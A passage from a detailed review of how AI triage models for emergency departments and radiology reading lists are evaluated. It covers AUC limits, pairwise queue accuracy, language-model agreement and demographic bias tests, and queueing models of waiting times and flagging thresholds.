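The pooled AUC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). Within each study, the model's AUC was higher than that of conventional triage, by 0.065 to 0.120. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average across hospitals. A hospital thinking of buying a model needs the prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new setting and was 0.803 to 0.922. The bottom of that range is barely above the 0.797 that conventional triage achieved in one of the four studies. Four studies are also too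 few to estimate reliably how much hospitals differ. When Ashour and colleagues left out the largest study, which used a national registry, the prediction interval narrowed to 0.828 to 0.895.

The review by Ashour and colleagues also projected that using AI triage for 10,000 emergency visits could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false escalations. These projections are based on error rates from a few studies, and nobody has observed them in a hospital. Because the review gives the two ranges separately, there could be anywhere from about one to ten extra false escalations for each additional case caught.

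The projections also depend on how common critical illness is. Where a study did not report this, the reviewers typically assumed 5% to 10% of visits. A model that raises sensitivity by five percentage points catches 25 more critically ill patients per 10,000 visits if the rate is 5%, but only 15 more at the 3% seen in the Californian data.

Ashour and colleagues warn that a high AUC does not show that a model beats conventional triage at the threshold a hospital would use. Wu and colleagues' model, for example, had an AUC of 0.828 on the patients they had set aside for testing. At the chosen threshold, it caught 42 of the 64 patients who had a critical event and flagged about 105 who did not. Whether a lower threshold would be better depends on how many more false alarms the department's beds and staff could handle.

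Few of the studies reported calibration well enough for the reviewers to combine the results. External validation was also limited. Ashour and colleagues checked 14 prediction-model studies for risk of bias and rated one as low, seven as unclear and six as high, mostly because of weaknesses in the analysis.

### Five patients who wait together

A model can also have a high AUC and still order the queue badly. Suppose 100 patients arrive in one day and five turn out to need critical care. Four are obviously ill. The model scores them above everyone else, and staff see them at once. The fifth, Milo, has vague symptoms and joins four similar patients in the waiting room. The nurse has put him and those four at level 3.

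| Patient | Model's risk score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ivo | 14% | Went home |
| Jana | 12% | Admitted to a ward |
| Karim | 11% | Went home |
| Lena | 9% | Went home |
| Milo | 8% | Needed critical care |

To calculate the AUC for the day, researchers would compare each of the five critical patients with each of the other 95, making 475 pairs. The four obviously ill patients rank higher in all 380 of their pairs. Suppose 20 of the other 95, including the four in the waiting room, scored above Milo. He then ranks higher in 75 of his 95 pairs, so the AUC is 455/475, or 0.96, even though the model put him last in the one queue where the nurse needed help.

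Pairwise accuracy within the queue measures this directly. It covers only pairs of patients who were waiting at the same time and whose urgency differed:

pairwise accuracy = (C + ½T) / N

Here N is the number of such pairs, C is the number in which the model put the more urgent patient first, and T is the number in which it gave both patients the same score.

The five waiting patients form ten pairs. In three pairs both patients went home, so neither was more urgent, and seven pairs are left to score. If critical care counts as more urgent than admission, and admission as more urgent than going home, the model ordered only two of the seven correctly, putting Jana before Karim and before Lena. Its accuracy is 2/7, or 29%. The nurse gave both patients the same level in all seven pairs, and each tie counts as half, so the nurse scores 50%. One queue is weak evidence, so a proper test would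 combine thousands. It would also need the times each patient arrived and was seen, to establish which patients were waiting at the same time.

How ties are counted can change the result considerably. Spangler and colleagues counted a decision as correct when the patients turned out to be equally urgent. Under that rule, the model in the example would score 5/10, or 50%, instead of 29%. If a tenth of pairs are equally urgent, a coin toss would score 55% on average under the same rule.

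When the model itself produces ties, researchers can give half credit, as in the formula, or shuffle the tied patients many times and average the results. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach with models that sorted patients' messages to doctors into six urgency levels. The scores varied greatly between shuffles, so a single ordering of a list with many ties can score well or badly by luck.

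Gatto and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes with the gap in urgency between the two messages in a pair. On real patient messages, their best model picked the more urgent one in 92% of pairs at least four levels apart, 78% of pairs two or three levels apart, and 72% of pairs one level apart. A small model without special training was right on 86% of the pairs with the widest gap and 51% of those one level apart, about as good as guessing. A model can therefore score high on a test simply because the test includes many pairs with wide gaps.

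Before their trial, Spangler and colleagues made a comparison closer to a real queue. In pilot data, Swedish dispatchers had sent the available ambulance to the patient with the highest early warning score 65.3% of the time. A simulation suggested the model would do so in 70.3% of cases. But the dispatchers had chosen between patients who were waiting at the same time, while the simulation used random pairs of eligible patients, and this may explain part of the five-point difference.

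### Language models on real triage data

Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) also used pairs in an early large test of a language model, *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*. They drew 10,000 pairs from 251,401 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and asked GPT-4 which patient in each pair was more acutely ill. Its answer matched the triage levels in 89% of pairs. A UCSF news article, *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024), quotes Williams on a possible use, when two patients need to go to hospital and there is only one ambulance.

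The test pairs were easier than that. Williams and colleagues used equal numbers of all ten combinations of different levels, so pairs of level 1 and level 5 patients were as common as pairs of level 2 and level 3 patients. GPT-4 was right almost every time on the first combination and 75% of the time on the second. When the researchers weighted the results by how common each combination was, accuracy fell to 83%. They also left out pairs of patients at the same level. In a department where 61% of patients are at level 3, as in the Californian data, 37% of random pairs would be two level 3 patients.

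The comparison with a human was small. On 500 pairs, GPT-4 scored 88% and one doctor, Williams, scored 86%. Williams had two years of postgraduate training and read the same extracts as GPT-4. The extracts came from notes that emergency physicians wrote after triage, so they may contain information that the triage nurse did not have. Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4, but testing one on the same pairs would have the same weaknesses.

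Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, avoided hand-picked cases by including every adult who walked into a German emergency department over five months, 16,107 visits in all. The models received the information collected at triage and assigned an Emergency Severity Index level. The researchers measured agreement with the nurses by quadratic-weighted kappa:

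κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O / Σ(i − j)²E

For each combination of nurse level i and model level j, O is how often it occurred and E is how often it would occur by chance. Because the difference between the levels is squared, a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only the approach that took the model through the triage procedure step by step achieved substantial agreement. Benning and colleagues concluded that such instructions seem to matter more than the choice or size of the model.

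The models were also overconfident, with average gaps between stated confidence and accuracy ranging from 0.099 to 0.355. A gap of 0.355 would arise if a model's stated confidence was 90% and it was right about 55% of the time. A nurse could not use the stated confidence to decide when to trust the model. When the researchers tested repeatability, output varied substantially in 23% of cases, so a patient's triage level could depend on which run the nurse saw.

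Some of this instability can be reduced in models that compare patients in pairs. Pokharel and colleagues found that repeated rankings agreed more closely when the software made more comparisons per patient. The extra comparisons did not make circular judgements rarer, because those come from the model's own answers.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki, Greece. DeepSeek had the highest kappa, 0.467, and the models tended to over-triage compared with the physicians. All the models received the same prompt, which asked for a triage level, a clinic and an admission decision at once, so better instructions might have helped. The researchers excluded answers in the wrong format, which removed 9.6% of DeepSeek's cases, more than for any other model. In live use, those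 patients would have had no triage level.

### Which answer counts as right

In all three of these studies, the reference standard was the level that a nurse or doctor had assigned. Nearly every record contains such a level, which makes it convenient to use, but a model cannot score higher than the clinicians whose decisions define the right answer. In the earlier table of 1,000 imaginary patients, the nurses missed 10 of the 30 critical patients. A model that copied the nurses would miss the same 10 and still have perfect agreement, while a model that caught them would score lower for doing so. Any prejudice in the nurses' ratings, such as against patients whose notes mention drug use, also becomes part of the right answer. Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right either, since Srirag and colleagues found that their models agreed with one another more than with the correct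 levels.

A panel of experts can correct some of these errors. In Wong and Wong's Hong Kong study, two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience each reviewed every case, and a third settled disagreements. They saw only what was known at triage and did not know the original level. The kappa between the nurses was 0.887, which gives a rough idea of how much agreement a model could reasonably achieve. But experts who read a note cannot see the patient, so they will miss anything the original triage nurse did not notice or write down.

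Later outcomes can show that everyone was wrong at triage. Wong and Wong had follow-up data for 226 of their patients and classed 130 as severe based on what happened next. Their full system, which looks up guidelines and past cases, had rated 124 of those 130 as urgent, while the original triage nurses had rated 117 as urgent. A comparison with the nurses' own levels could not have shown this advantage. However, using outcomes means judging a decision partly on events that nobody could have foreseen.

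Spangler and colleagues chose a standard between the two, the early warning score from the first vital signs the ambulance crew measured. Hospital admission habits cannot affect this score, and it differs from the outcomes used to train the model. But it will miss some dangerous conditions that leave vital signs normal. The crew also reaches the second patient later, so that patient's condition has had more time to change.

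### When treatment changes the outcome

A more serious problem is that all later outcomes reflect the care the patient received. If staff treat a patient quickly, the patient may never deteriorate, and the record then looks like that of someone who was never in danger. The Uppsala team noted a related bias in using death as an outcome, because clinicians are better at preventing death from some causes than from others.

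Suppose 20% of patients in group A will need intensive care if they wait two hours, but only 4% if a doctor sees them at once. In group B, 8% will need it however long they wait. Nurses recognise the danger in group A and always send those patients straight to a doctor, so the records show a risk of 4% for group A and 8% for group B. A model trained on these records ranks group B first. If staff follow that ranking and group A waits two hours, the share of group A needing intensive care rises from 4% to 20%.

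A retrospective test would not reveal the error, because its records come from the same department and have the same 4% and 8% rates. The model would appear well calibrated. The test would also count many of the nurses' decisions about group A as over-triage, since 96% of the patients they rushed through never needed intensive care.

Researchers can reduce the problem by counting urgent treatment as an outcome. Wu and colleagues counted several kinds of breathing support and the start of drugs to raise blood pressure, so a patient saved by such treatment still counts as critical, but one whose early antibiotics prevented a crisis does not. Vital signs taken before treatment avoid the problem, but they measure how ill a patient is, not how much they would gain from being seen first.

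### Decisions the records do not contain

Nurses made the decisions in past records without seeing a score. A score might have led a nurse to measure a pulse again or ask another question, which would have changed both the record and the next score.

The records also cannot show whether the nurses would have kept their own rating or taken the model's when the two differed. In the Hong Kong study, the nurses missed 13 of the 130 severe patients and the model missed 6. The team's sensitivity could have been anywhere from 85% to 100%, compared with 90% for the nurses alone, depending on which ratings the nurses chose and how many of the same patients both had missed.

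## Tests that change one detail in the record

Researchers can also edit past records to see which details affect a model's ranking. In a counterfactual test, they change one detail in a patient's record, such as sex, and run the model on both versions. Everything else is identical, so any consistent difference in priority must come from the edit.

Comparing group averages cannot isolate a cause the way changing one detail in a record can. Brooks (2024), in *When Relying on Historical Data, Do Not Apply Bias from Past Decisions*, reports that Black patients in the Californian triage data had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than white patients, and a 4.6% higher relative risk of over-triage. But the two groups may also have differed in age, illness or hospital, and researchers can adjust only for differences that the records contain.

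Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, write the test as an equation:

f(x, d₁) = f(x, d₂)

Here f is the model, x is the patient's clinical information, and d₁ and d₂ are two demographic descriptions, such as "white man" and "Black woman". Lee and colleagues count any difference between the two sides as bias.

The simplest summary of such a test is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two versions get different triage levels. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, swapped the gender and first name in 9,346 emergency records and found flip rates from 9.9% to 43.8% across five language models. The model with the highest rate, Nemotron 3 Super, rated the female version as less urgent in about 48% of its flips and the male version as less urgent in the rest. It therefore gave men and women similar levels on average, although the level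 often depended on the patient's stated gender.

Some flips are noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Young and Matthews therefore also ran unchanged records twice, and found that one model, Gemini 3 Flash, changed its answer in 0.4% of cases. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes another solution, switching off the random sampling that makes answers vary.

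### Pairs in which one patient later deteriorated

A flip shows that the model used the detail, but not which of its two answers was better. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas addressed this in a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* by using what later happened to the patients. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) and Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describe the procedure:

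1. The team took emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated.
2. It asked three open-source language models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should go first. With neutral clinical information, all three did well above chance.
3. It added one detail to the summary of the patient who deteriorated, and asked again.
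4. It counted how often the model's choice moved to the other patient.

The team ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. According to Alexander, describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department had a harmful effect with every model and at both hospitals. In up to 9.4% of comparisons, it shifted the choice away from the patient who deteriorated. A psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

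The two percentages are the worst results, not averages. They also don't show the net loss of accuracy, because an added detail can turn a wrong choice into a right one. Suppose a model chooses correctly in 650 of 1,000 pairs, and adding a label makes 94 right choices wrong and 20 wrong choices right. Accuracy falls from 65% to 57.6%, a drop of 7.4 percentage points.

Jarrett and colleagues also tested stigmatising language. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* describes this as wording, such as "non-compliant" or "poor historian", that disapproves of a patient's behaviour, doubts their reported symptoms or stereotypes them. Staff copy old notes into new ones, so one clinician's remark can influence many later readers.

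In every comparison of neutral and stigmatising wording, the stigmatising version did more damage, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the wordings differed in the facts they stated as well as in tone. One pair compared "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months", and a patient can fit either description without fitting the other. Another compared being treated for opioid addiction with having injected heroin that day. Recent heroin use could be a reason to see a patient sooner, so a model that lowers the patient's priority because of it makes a worse error than it would if the wordings differed only in tone.

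### Studies that found shifts by sex, race and proxy details

Earlier tests found that demographic labels change triage. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases with 32 demographic variations. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that the models occasionally changed a patient's triage priority. The models also recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than clinically indicated.

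Two of the five models that Young and Matthews tested put women at a disadvantage. DeepSeek V3.1 rated the female version of a record as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the male version, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 1.34 times as often. Researchers in Bordeaux used the same kind of test to study their own hospital's staff, training a model on triage records and then swapping the patient's sex. According to Young and Matthews, otherwise identical patients got a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the record described them as female. Healthcare in Europe's *How AI can help detect and reduce bias in emergency medicine* explains that such a model is likely to reproduce the biases of the staff whose decisions it learned from, and so can help measure them.

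When changing a patient's race shifted the triage level, the shift mostly favoured groups that often receive worse care from human clinicians. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, ran five models on 120 emergency cases and found that changing "White" to "Black" altered the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings. The Black version was usually rated more urgent. In one model, it was rated more urgent in 63 of the altered readings and less urgent in 26, and in another the counts were 99 and 11. The usual check of comparing accuracy between groups would have missed this, because the average error for the two versions differed by at most 0.034 of a triage level.

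The models' explanations would not have alerted a nurse to the effect either. In a further test, teams of five copies of a model discussed each case and wrote down their reasons. The two versions of the patient got different levels in 62 of 720 paired runs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those differences mentioned race.

Lee and colleagues made 12 versions of each record, covering two sexes and six racial groups, and tested seven models. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05. White men ranked last or joint last for priority in only three of the seven models, based on the paper's averages, although Lee and colleagues describe them as the least prioritised group in all seven. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, showed no significant differences by sex or race.

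A model can also treat groups differently even when the record doesn't state which group a patient belongs to, by using a proxy, a detail more common in one group than in another. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) added 32 such details to 220 emergency records, each in a favourable and an unfavourable wording, and asked GPT-4o mini for a triage level. For three-quarters of the details, the two wordings led to significantly different levels. For some, both wordings moved the level in the same direction, which suggests that mentioning the subject may have mattered more than what was said about it.

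Arrival by ambulance made the model rate patients as more urgent. In the Boston data, white patients were more likely than Black patients at the same triage level to arrive by ambulance, so this effect could move white patients ahead of equally ill Black patients. Wang, Wang and Yang found the opposite effect for the race label itself, and a model that used both details could be biased in both directions.

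### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the reference standard, and both studies could be right about the same model. In their Dallas test, Jarrett and colleagues looked for choices that moved away from the patient who deteriorated, whereas Wang, Wang and Yang counted any difference between the two versions. If the word "Black" makes a model rate a patient as more urgent, adding it to the record of the patient who deteriorated pushes the model towards the right choice, and the Dallas test finds no harm. The harm would appear only if the researchers added the word to the other patient's record.

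Wording explains some of the remaining differences. In Zhang's description, the uninsured patient also put off care because of the cost, so the model may have responded to the delay rather than the lack of insurance. Young and Matthews found a similar problem in their own swap, which changed two details at once. When they changed only the gender, Gemini no longer favoured either sex, but DeepSeek still rated the female version as less urgent 1.57 times as often.

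Flip rates also differed more than fourfold between models on the same records. Jarrett's finding on race covers three open-source models and may not hold for others.

A small test can also miss a real effect. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports no significant effect of race or sex in 960 responses from OpenAI's consumer health tool, but the confidence intervals were wide enough to include clinically important differences. The test did detect a much larger effect in borderline cases, where the odds of a changed recommendation were almost 12 times higher when family or friends played down the symptoms. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

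The studies disagree about whether step-by-step reasoning helps. Lee and colleagues found that it reduced demographic differences, while Young and Matthews found that it raised the flip rate in four of five models. Lee and colleagues compared average levels, which step-by-step reasoning might bring closer together while making individual answers less stable. The two studies also tested different models.

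### When a detail carries real information

When Young and Matthews removed name, age and gender, Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when they gave it an unchanged record twice. Agreement with the nurses fell only slightly. But a hospital could not simply delete these details, because age and sex can matter clinically. Abdominal pain in a woman of 25 may be an ectopic pregnancy, an emergency that a nurse would not consider in a man of 70. A changed answer is therefore not always an error. Lee and colleagues accept that sex can justify a different triage decision, but treated every difference as bias because the Emergency Severity Index has no rules based on demographics.

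The objection is stronger for some of Zhang's details. One is that the patient left hospital within the past two weeks. Such a patient may have a complication of the earlier illness or treatment, so a model that raises the patient's priority may be right.

Jarrett's use of outcomes answers part of the objection. If a label moves a patient who later deteriorated into second place, the new choice is wrong for that pair, whatever the label usually means. But this does not show that the model should ignore the label. The team added details to the record of the patient who deteriorated, so any detail that lowers priority looks harmful, even if it signals lower risk.

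Suppose that, among patients who look equally ill, 4% of frequent visitors and 6% of infrequent visitors deteriorate. If we pair patients from the two groups and look only at pairs in which exactly one deteriorates, that patient will be the infrequent visitor about 60% of the time. A model that ranked the infrequent visitor first would therefore be right more often than wrong in these pairs, but a test that adds the "frequent visitor" label only to patients who deteriorated would count only the model's mistakes.

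To find out whether a model gives the "frequent visitor" label too much weight, researchers would have to compare its predicted risks for real frequent visitors with how often those patients deteriorate. Good calibration alone would not be enough to rule out the problem. DeepSeek's triage levels were almost equally well calibrated for men and women against later hospital admission, but it rated the female version of a record as less urgent twice as often as the male version.

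### Deleting a field

The same method can test how a model handles missing data. Researchers delete one field from a complete record and see whether the patient's place on the list changes. A change is often reasonable. If a patient's oxygen saturation is 84%, deleting the reading removes the main evidence of danger. But software that fills the gap with a typical value, such as 97%, will move the patient down the list. A safer design would hold the patient's place and prompt the nurse to take a reading. Researchers could usefully report how often a deletion lowers the priority of patients who later deteriorated.

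Comparing complete records with incomplete ones does not isolate the effect of missing data, because the most urgent patients may have the most gaps, as they did in Uppsala. Lee and colleagues tested models on a sample of 1,000 patients chosen to include incomplete records, and concluded that language models cope better with them than conventional models do. Their best language-model method, which looks up similar past cases, had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.654, compared with 0.572 for a small neural network, but both were 68% accurate. Sebastian and colleagues deliberately removed data, but they removed all the blood tests together, so their benchmark cannot show which single missing result would change a patient's place.

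### From a pair to a waiting room

Alexander notes that the models in Jarrett's study compared two patients at a time and never ranked a full waiting room. The same fall in a score can have different effects in a queue. If a label lowers a patient's risk score from 12% to 10% and four other patients have scores in between, the patient drops four places. If the next patient's score is 7%, the order stays the same. Researchers running counterfactual tests on real queues would need to report how many places patients lose and, where possible, how many extra minutes they wait.

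The evidence also comes from few hospitals. Lee, Young, Wang and Zhang all used records from Beth Israel Deaconess, which also supplied some of Jarrett's.

None of these tests included a clinician who could accept or overrule the model's ranking. A nurse might ignore a low ranking caused by the words "frequent visitor" if the patient is grey and sweating. But the nurse reads the same record, and biased advice can mislead clinicians. UT Southwestern describes a similar pattern in human triage, where staff label some patients "frequent flyers". The nurse and the model may underestimate the same patient's urgency for the same reason, and the nurse could then mistake the model's low score for independent confirmation.

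## Mathematical models of the queue: capacity, thresholds and waiting times

A patient who loses four places in a queue may wait an extra two minutes or two hours, depending on how long each patient takes and how busy the staff are. Researchers estimate such delays using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, or a computer simulation of the department. Both methods can show how a ranking would affect everyone in the queue before a hospital tries it on real patients.

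A ranking changes the order of the work but does not add staff. Suppose three scans arrive together and one clinician takes 10 minutes to read each. The patients wait 0, 10 and 20 minutes, or 30 minutes in total, whatever the order. Moving the last patient to the front shortens that patient's wait by 20 minutes and lengthens the other two waits by 10 minutes each. The order affects the total only if some scans take longer than others, in which case reading the quick ones first reduces it.

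### One radiologist and two classes of scan

The simplest useful model has one radiologist and one AI tool, which flags some scans as urgent. Scans arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per minute, and take S minutes to read on average. The radiologist reads flagged scans before unflagged ones, takes each group in order of arrival, and always finishes the current scan before starting another. The share of time the radiologist is busy is ρ = λS, which has to be below 1, or the queue grows without limit.

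Reading times follow an exponential distribution, which means many short readings and a few long ones. Under this distribution, the time left on a reading averages S however long the radiologist has already spent on it. A new scan arrives during a reading with probability ρ, so the scan in hand delays it by an average of

R = ρS

Without AI, a new scan also waits for every scan ahead of it. The average number waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait W, a result known as Little's law. Those λW scans take S minutes each, which adds λWS = ρW to the wait:

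W = R + ρW, so W = R / (1 − ρ)

With AI, a flagged scan waits only for the scan in hand and the flagged scans ahead of it. If flagged scans take up a share ρ₁ of the radiologist's time, then

W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, so W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁)

An unflagged scan waits for the scan in hand, for all the flagged and unflagged scans ahead of it, and for any flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it. With ρ₂ as the share of time spent on unflagged scans,

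W₂ = R + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂

The first two terms add up to W₁, and ρ₁ + ρ₂ = ρ, so

W₂ = W₁ / (1 − ρ)

Suppose that reading a scan takes 10 minutes on average, the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, and the tool flags 20% of scans. Then R is 8 minutes and ρ₁ is 0.16. Without AI, patients wait an average of 8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes. With AI, flagged patients wait an average of 8 / 0.84 = 9.5 minutes and unflagged patients wait 9.5 / 0.2 = 47.6 minutes. The average over all patients is still 40 minutes. A sick patient whom the tool misses therefore waits 7.6 minutes longer on average than without AI.

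| Radiologist busy | Mean wait without AI | Flagged, with AI | Unflagged, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 10 min | 5.6 min | 11.1 min |
| 80% | 40 min | 9.5 min | 47.6 min |
| 90% | 90 min | 11.0 min | 109.8 min |

At 50% utilisation, a flagged patient waits only 4.4 minutes less, because the queue is seldom long. At 90%, a flagged patient waits 79 minutes less, but a patient the tool misses waits almost 20 minutes longer. A hospital that tests a tool in a quiet month could therefore conclude that it makes little difference, while a busier hospital could find that the same software does both more good and more harm.

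The average saving for sick patients depends on the tool's sensitivity and on how many scans it flags:

average saving = (sensitivity − share flagged) × (W₂ − W₁)

With a sensitivity of 90% in the 80% case, the average saving for sick patients is 0.7 × 38.1, or about 27 minutes. Nine in ten of them save 30.5 minutes, while the tenth waits 7.6 minutes longer. A tool that flagged scans at random would have a sensitivity equal to the share it flagged, so it would save no time on average.

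The same equations can model a radiologist who does not always follow the tool. If the radiologist moves only half of the flagged scans forward, regardless of how ill the patients are, those patients wait 8.7 minutes and everyone else waits 43.5. Flagged patients then wait 26.1 minutes on average, compared with 9.5 if the radiologist always follows the tool, so following it for half of the flagged scans gives slightly less than half the benefit.

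### Several AI tools on one reading list

Hospitals increasingly use more than one AI triage tool. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 87 AI triage devices for medical images that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. Most look for a single disease. The four researchers, who all work at the FDA, built software called multi-QuCAD that uses formulas and simulation to predict waiting times when several tools sort one reading list.

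The software covers two ways of ordering flagged scans. Under a "priority" protocol, every flagged scan joins one urgent queue in order of arrival. Under a "hierarchical" protocol, the hospital ranks the diseases, and scans flagged for the most time-sensitive one go first.

Under the hierarchical protocol, one tool's false positives, the healthy patients it flags by mistake, delay another tool's true positives. If the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, and tools A and B each flag 10% of scans with A's read first, A's patients wait 8.7 minutes, B's wait 10.4 and the rest wait 47.6. If A becomes less specific and flags 20% while B stays the same, B's patients wait 12.5 minutes and unflagged patients wait 52.6.

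The software also covers radiologists who drop the scan in hand as soon as a more urgent one arrives. In the 80% example with one tool, interrupting cuts the flagged wait from 9.5 minutes to 1.9. Unflagged patients wait 49.5 minutes in all, including the interruptions, instead of 47.6. (The paper's two formulas for a priority queue without interruptions, as printed, give these interrupted figures. Its general formula for several classes gives the correct 9.5 and 47.6.)

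Mastrianni and colleagues simulated brain scans for three conditions: a blocked large artery, bleeding under the brain's outer lining (subdural haemorrhage) and bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage). They set the average reading time at 30 minutes. For the tools' accuracy, they used the average sensitivities and specificities of FDA-cleared products, which were between 91% and 94%.

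A tool that flagged only blocked arteries shortened the wait for patients with that condition and lengthened it for patients with subdural bleeding. The researchers then varied the tool's threshold while keeping the radiologist busy 80% of the time. The benefit peaked when the tool wrongly flagged about 20% of scans without a blocked artery, and patients with subdural bleeding then waited less than about 15 minutes longer on average. With more false positives, their delay grew to about 50 minutes. The benefit to patients with blocked arteries also shrank, because they were queueing behind healthy people who had been wrongly flagged.

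Adding a tool for subdural bleeding made waits for that group shorter than with no AI, when they had been longer, and hardly changed waits for patients with blocked arteries. But the two tools' thresholds interact. If the artery tool was so strict that it flagged nobody, patients with blocked arteries waited longer than with no AI, because patients flagged by the subdural tool went ahead of them.

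The third scenario added patients with subarachnoid bleeding but no tool to detect it. These patients waited much longer than without AI, and the delay was about the same under both protocols, which differ only in how they order flagged scans. The subdural tool also analysed their scans and wrongly flagged some, which shortened those patients' waits. When the researchers made the tool less specific, it wrongly flagged so many that the group waited less than without AI.

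This last scenario is somewhat artificial, because the accuracy figures for the subdural tool came from products that detect any bleeding inside the skull, and such a product might well flag subarachnoid bleeding too. The result is more useful as a warning about any urgent condition that no tool covers. A manufacturer that reports waits only for patients with its target disease would miss this harm.

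The researchers also included only one radiologist in the scenarios, to estimate the largest possible savings and delays. They had checked an earlier version of the model, for one tool and one disease, against real hospital data, but have not checked the version for several tools this way. Only live studies of scan prioritisation can show whether departments get the waits the equations predict.

### Limited places and imperfect compliance

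In the reading-list model, everyone is seen eventually. Some hospital services, such as a team that can check only 20 patients in a shift, cannot reach everyone in time. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models how many patients an AI tool should flag in that situation, given that people don't always act on a flag.

Their model has three stages:

1. An algorithm scores everyone and flags those above a threshold.
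2. A flag makes a request for care more likely, but some flagged patients never make one and some unflagged patients do. In a hospital, the "request" may be a clinician's decision to check on the patient.
3. If requests exceed the available places, staff choose among them at random, as happens roughly under first come, first served.

The aim is to serve as many patients who truly need care as possible. A strict threshold can leave places unfilled, while a loose one can bring in so many requests that patients with little need take places from those with greater need.

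Chan and colleagues illustrate this with 100 people whose chances of needing care range evenly from 0 to 100%, and an algorithm that ranks them perfectly. An unflagged person has a 10% chance of requesting care, and a flagged person 60%. The table shows the average number of people in need who get a place at each of the three capacities in their example.

| Share flagged | Expected requests | In need and served, 10 places | 20 places | 40 places |
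|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 15 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| 40% | 30 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| 60% | 40 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |

With 40 places, flagging the top 40% produces only 30 requests and leaves 10 places empty. Flagging 60% fills all 40 places and serves five more people in need. With 10 places, the best share to flag is about 30%, because flagging more people adds patients with less need who compete for the same places.

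With 20 places, flagging 30% of people instead of 20% slightly raises the average chance of needing care among those who get a place, from 70% to 71%. Flagging 20% brings in exactly 20 requests, but 8 of them come from unflagged people, whose average chance of needing care is only 40%. Flagging 30% brings in 25 requests, of which 7 come from unflagged people. The flagged group's average falls from 90% to 85%, but this is outweighed by flagged people getting a larger share of the places.

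Chan and colleagues prove that the best threshold follows a simple rule. Let N be the number of people, M the number of places, p₀ the chance of a request without a flag, and Δ the amount a flag adds to that chance. The share that just fills the places is

(M/N − p₀) / Δ

limited to between 0 and 100%. A second share gives the highest average need among people who make requests, and it does not depend on capacity. The clinic should flag whichever share is larger. In the example, the second share is 29%. The first is 60% with 40 places, 20% with 20 places and 0% with 10 places, so the clinic should flag 60%, 29% and 29%.

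A threshold that developers choose from sensitivity and specificity alone cannot follow this rule, because it stays the same when a colleague is off sick and the clinic loses half its places. Setting the threshold so that requests match places is better, but it can fail too. With 10 places, unprompted requests already fill the clinic, so this method flags nobody and the clinic serves 5.0 people in need instead of 7.1.

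In this example, the loss from flagging 40% instead of 30% is only 0.1 of a patient when there are 10 places, but the loss from the same 40% threshold is five patients when there are 40 places. A service unsure of its capacity would lose less here by flagging slightly too many people than by flagging far too few. That advice would not suit a ward where every extra alert also interrupts a nurse, because the model doesn't account for interruptions.

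The assumption most open to doubt in triage is that staff choose among requests at random, because they try to see the sickest first. Chan and colleagues therefore also simulated services that give some or all of their places to the highest-scoring requesters. The rule stayed close to the best threshold across most of that range. When staff allocated every place by score, crowding out disappeared, and flagging everyone could be the best policy.

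### Choosing a model for the capacity available

Capacity also affects which algorithm a hospital should choose. The AUC gives weight to every possible threshold, but a team that can check only 30 of 200 patients has no reason to use a threshold that flags half of them. A model's accuracy at that threshold is therefore irrelevant to the team.

Chan and colleagues propose the Operational AUC (OpAUC), which counts only the thresholds a hospital would use:

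OpAUC = average over c of [ c × (p₀ + Δ × TPR) / (p₀ + Δ × x) ]

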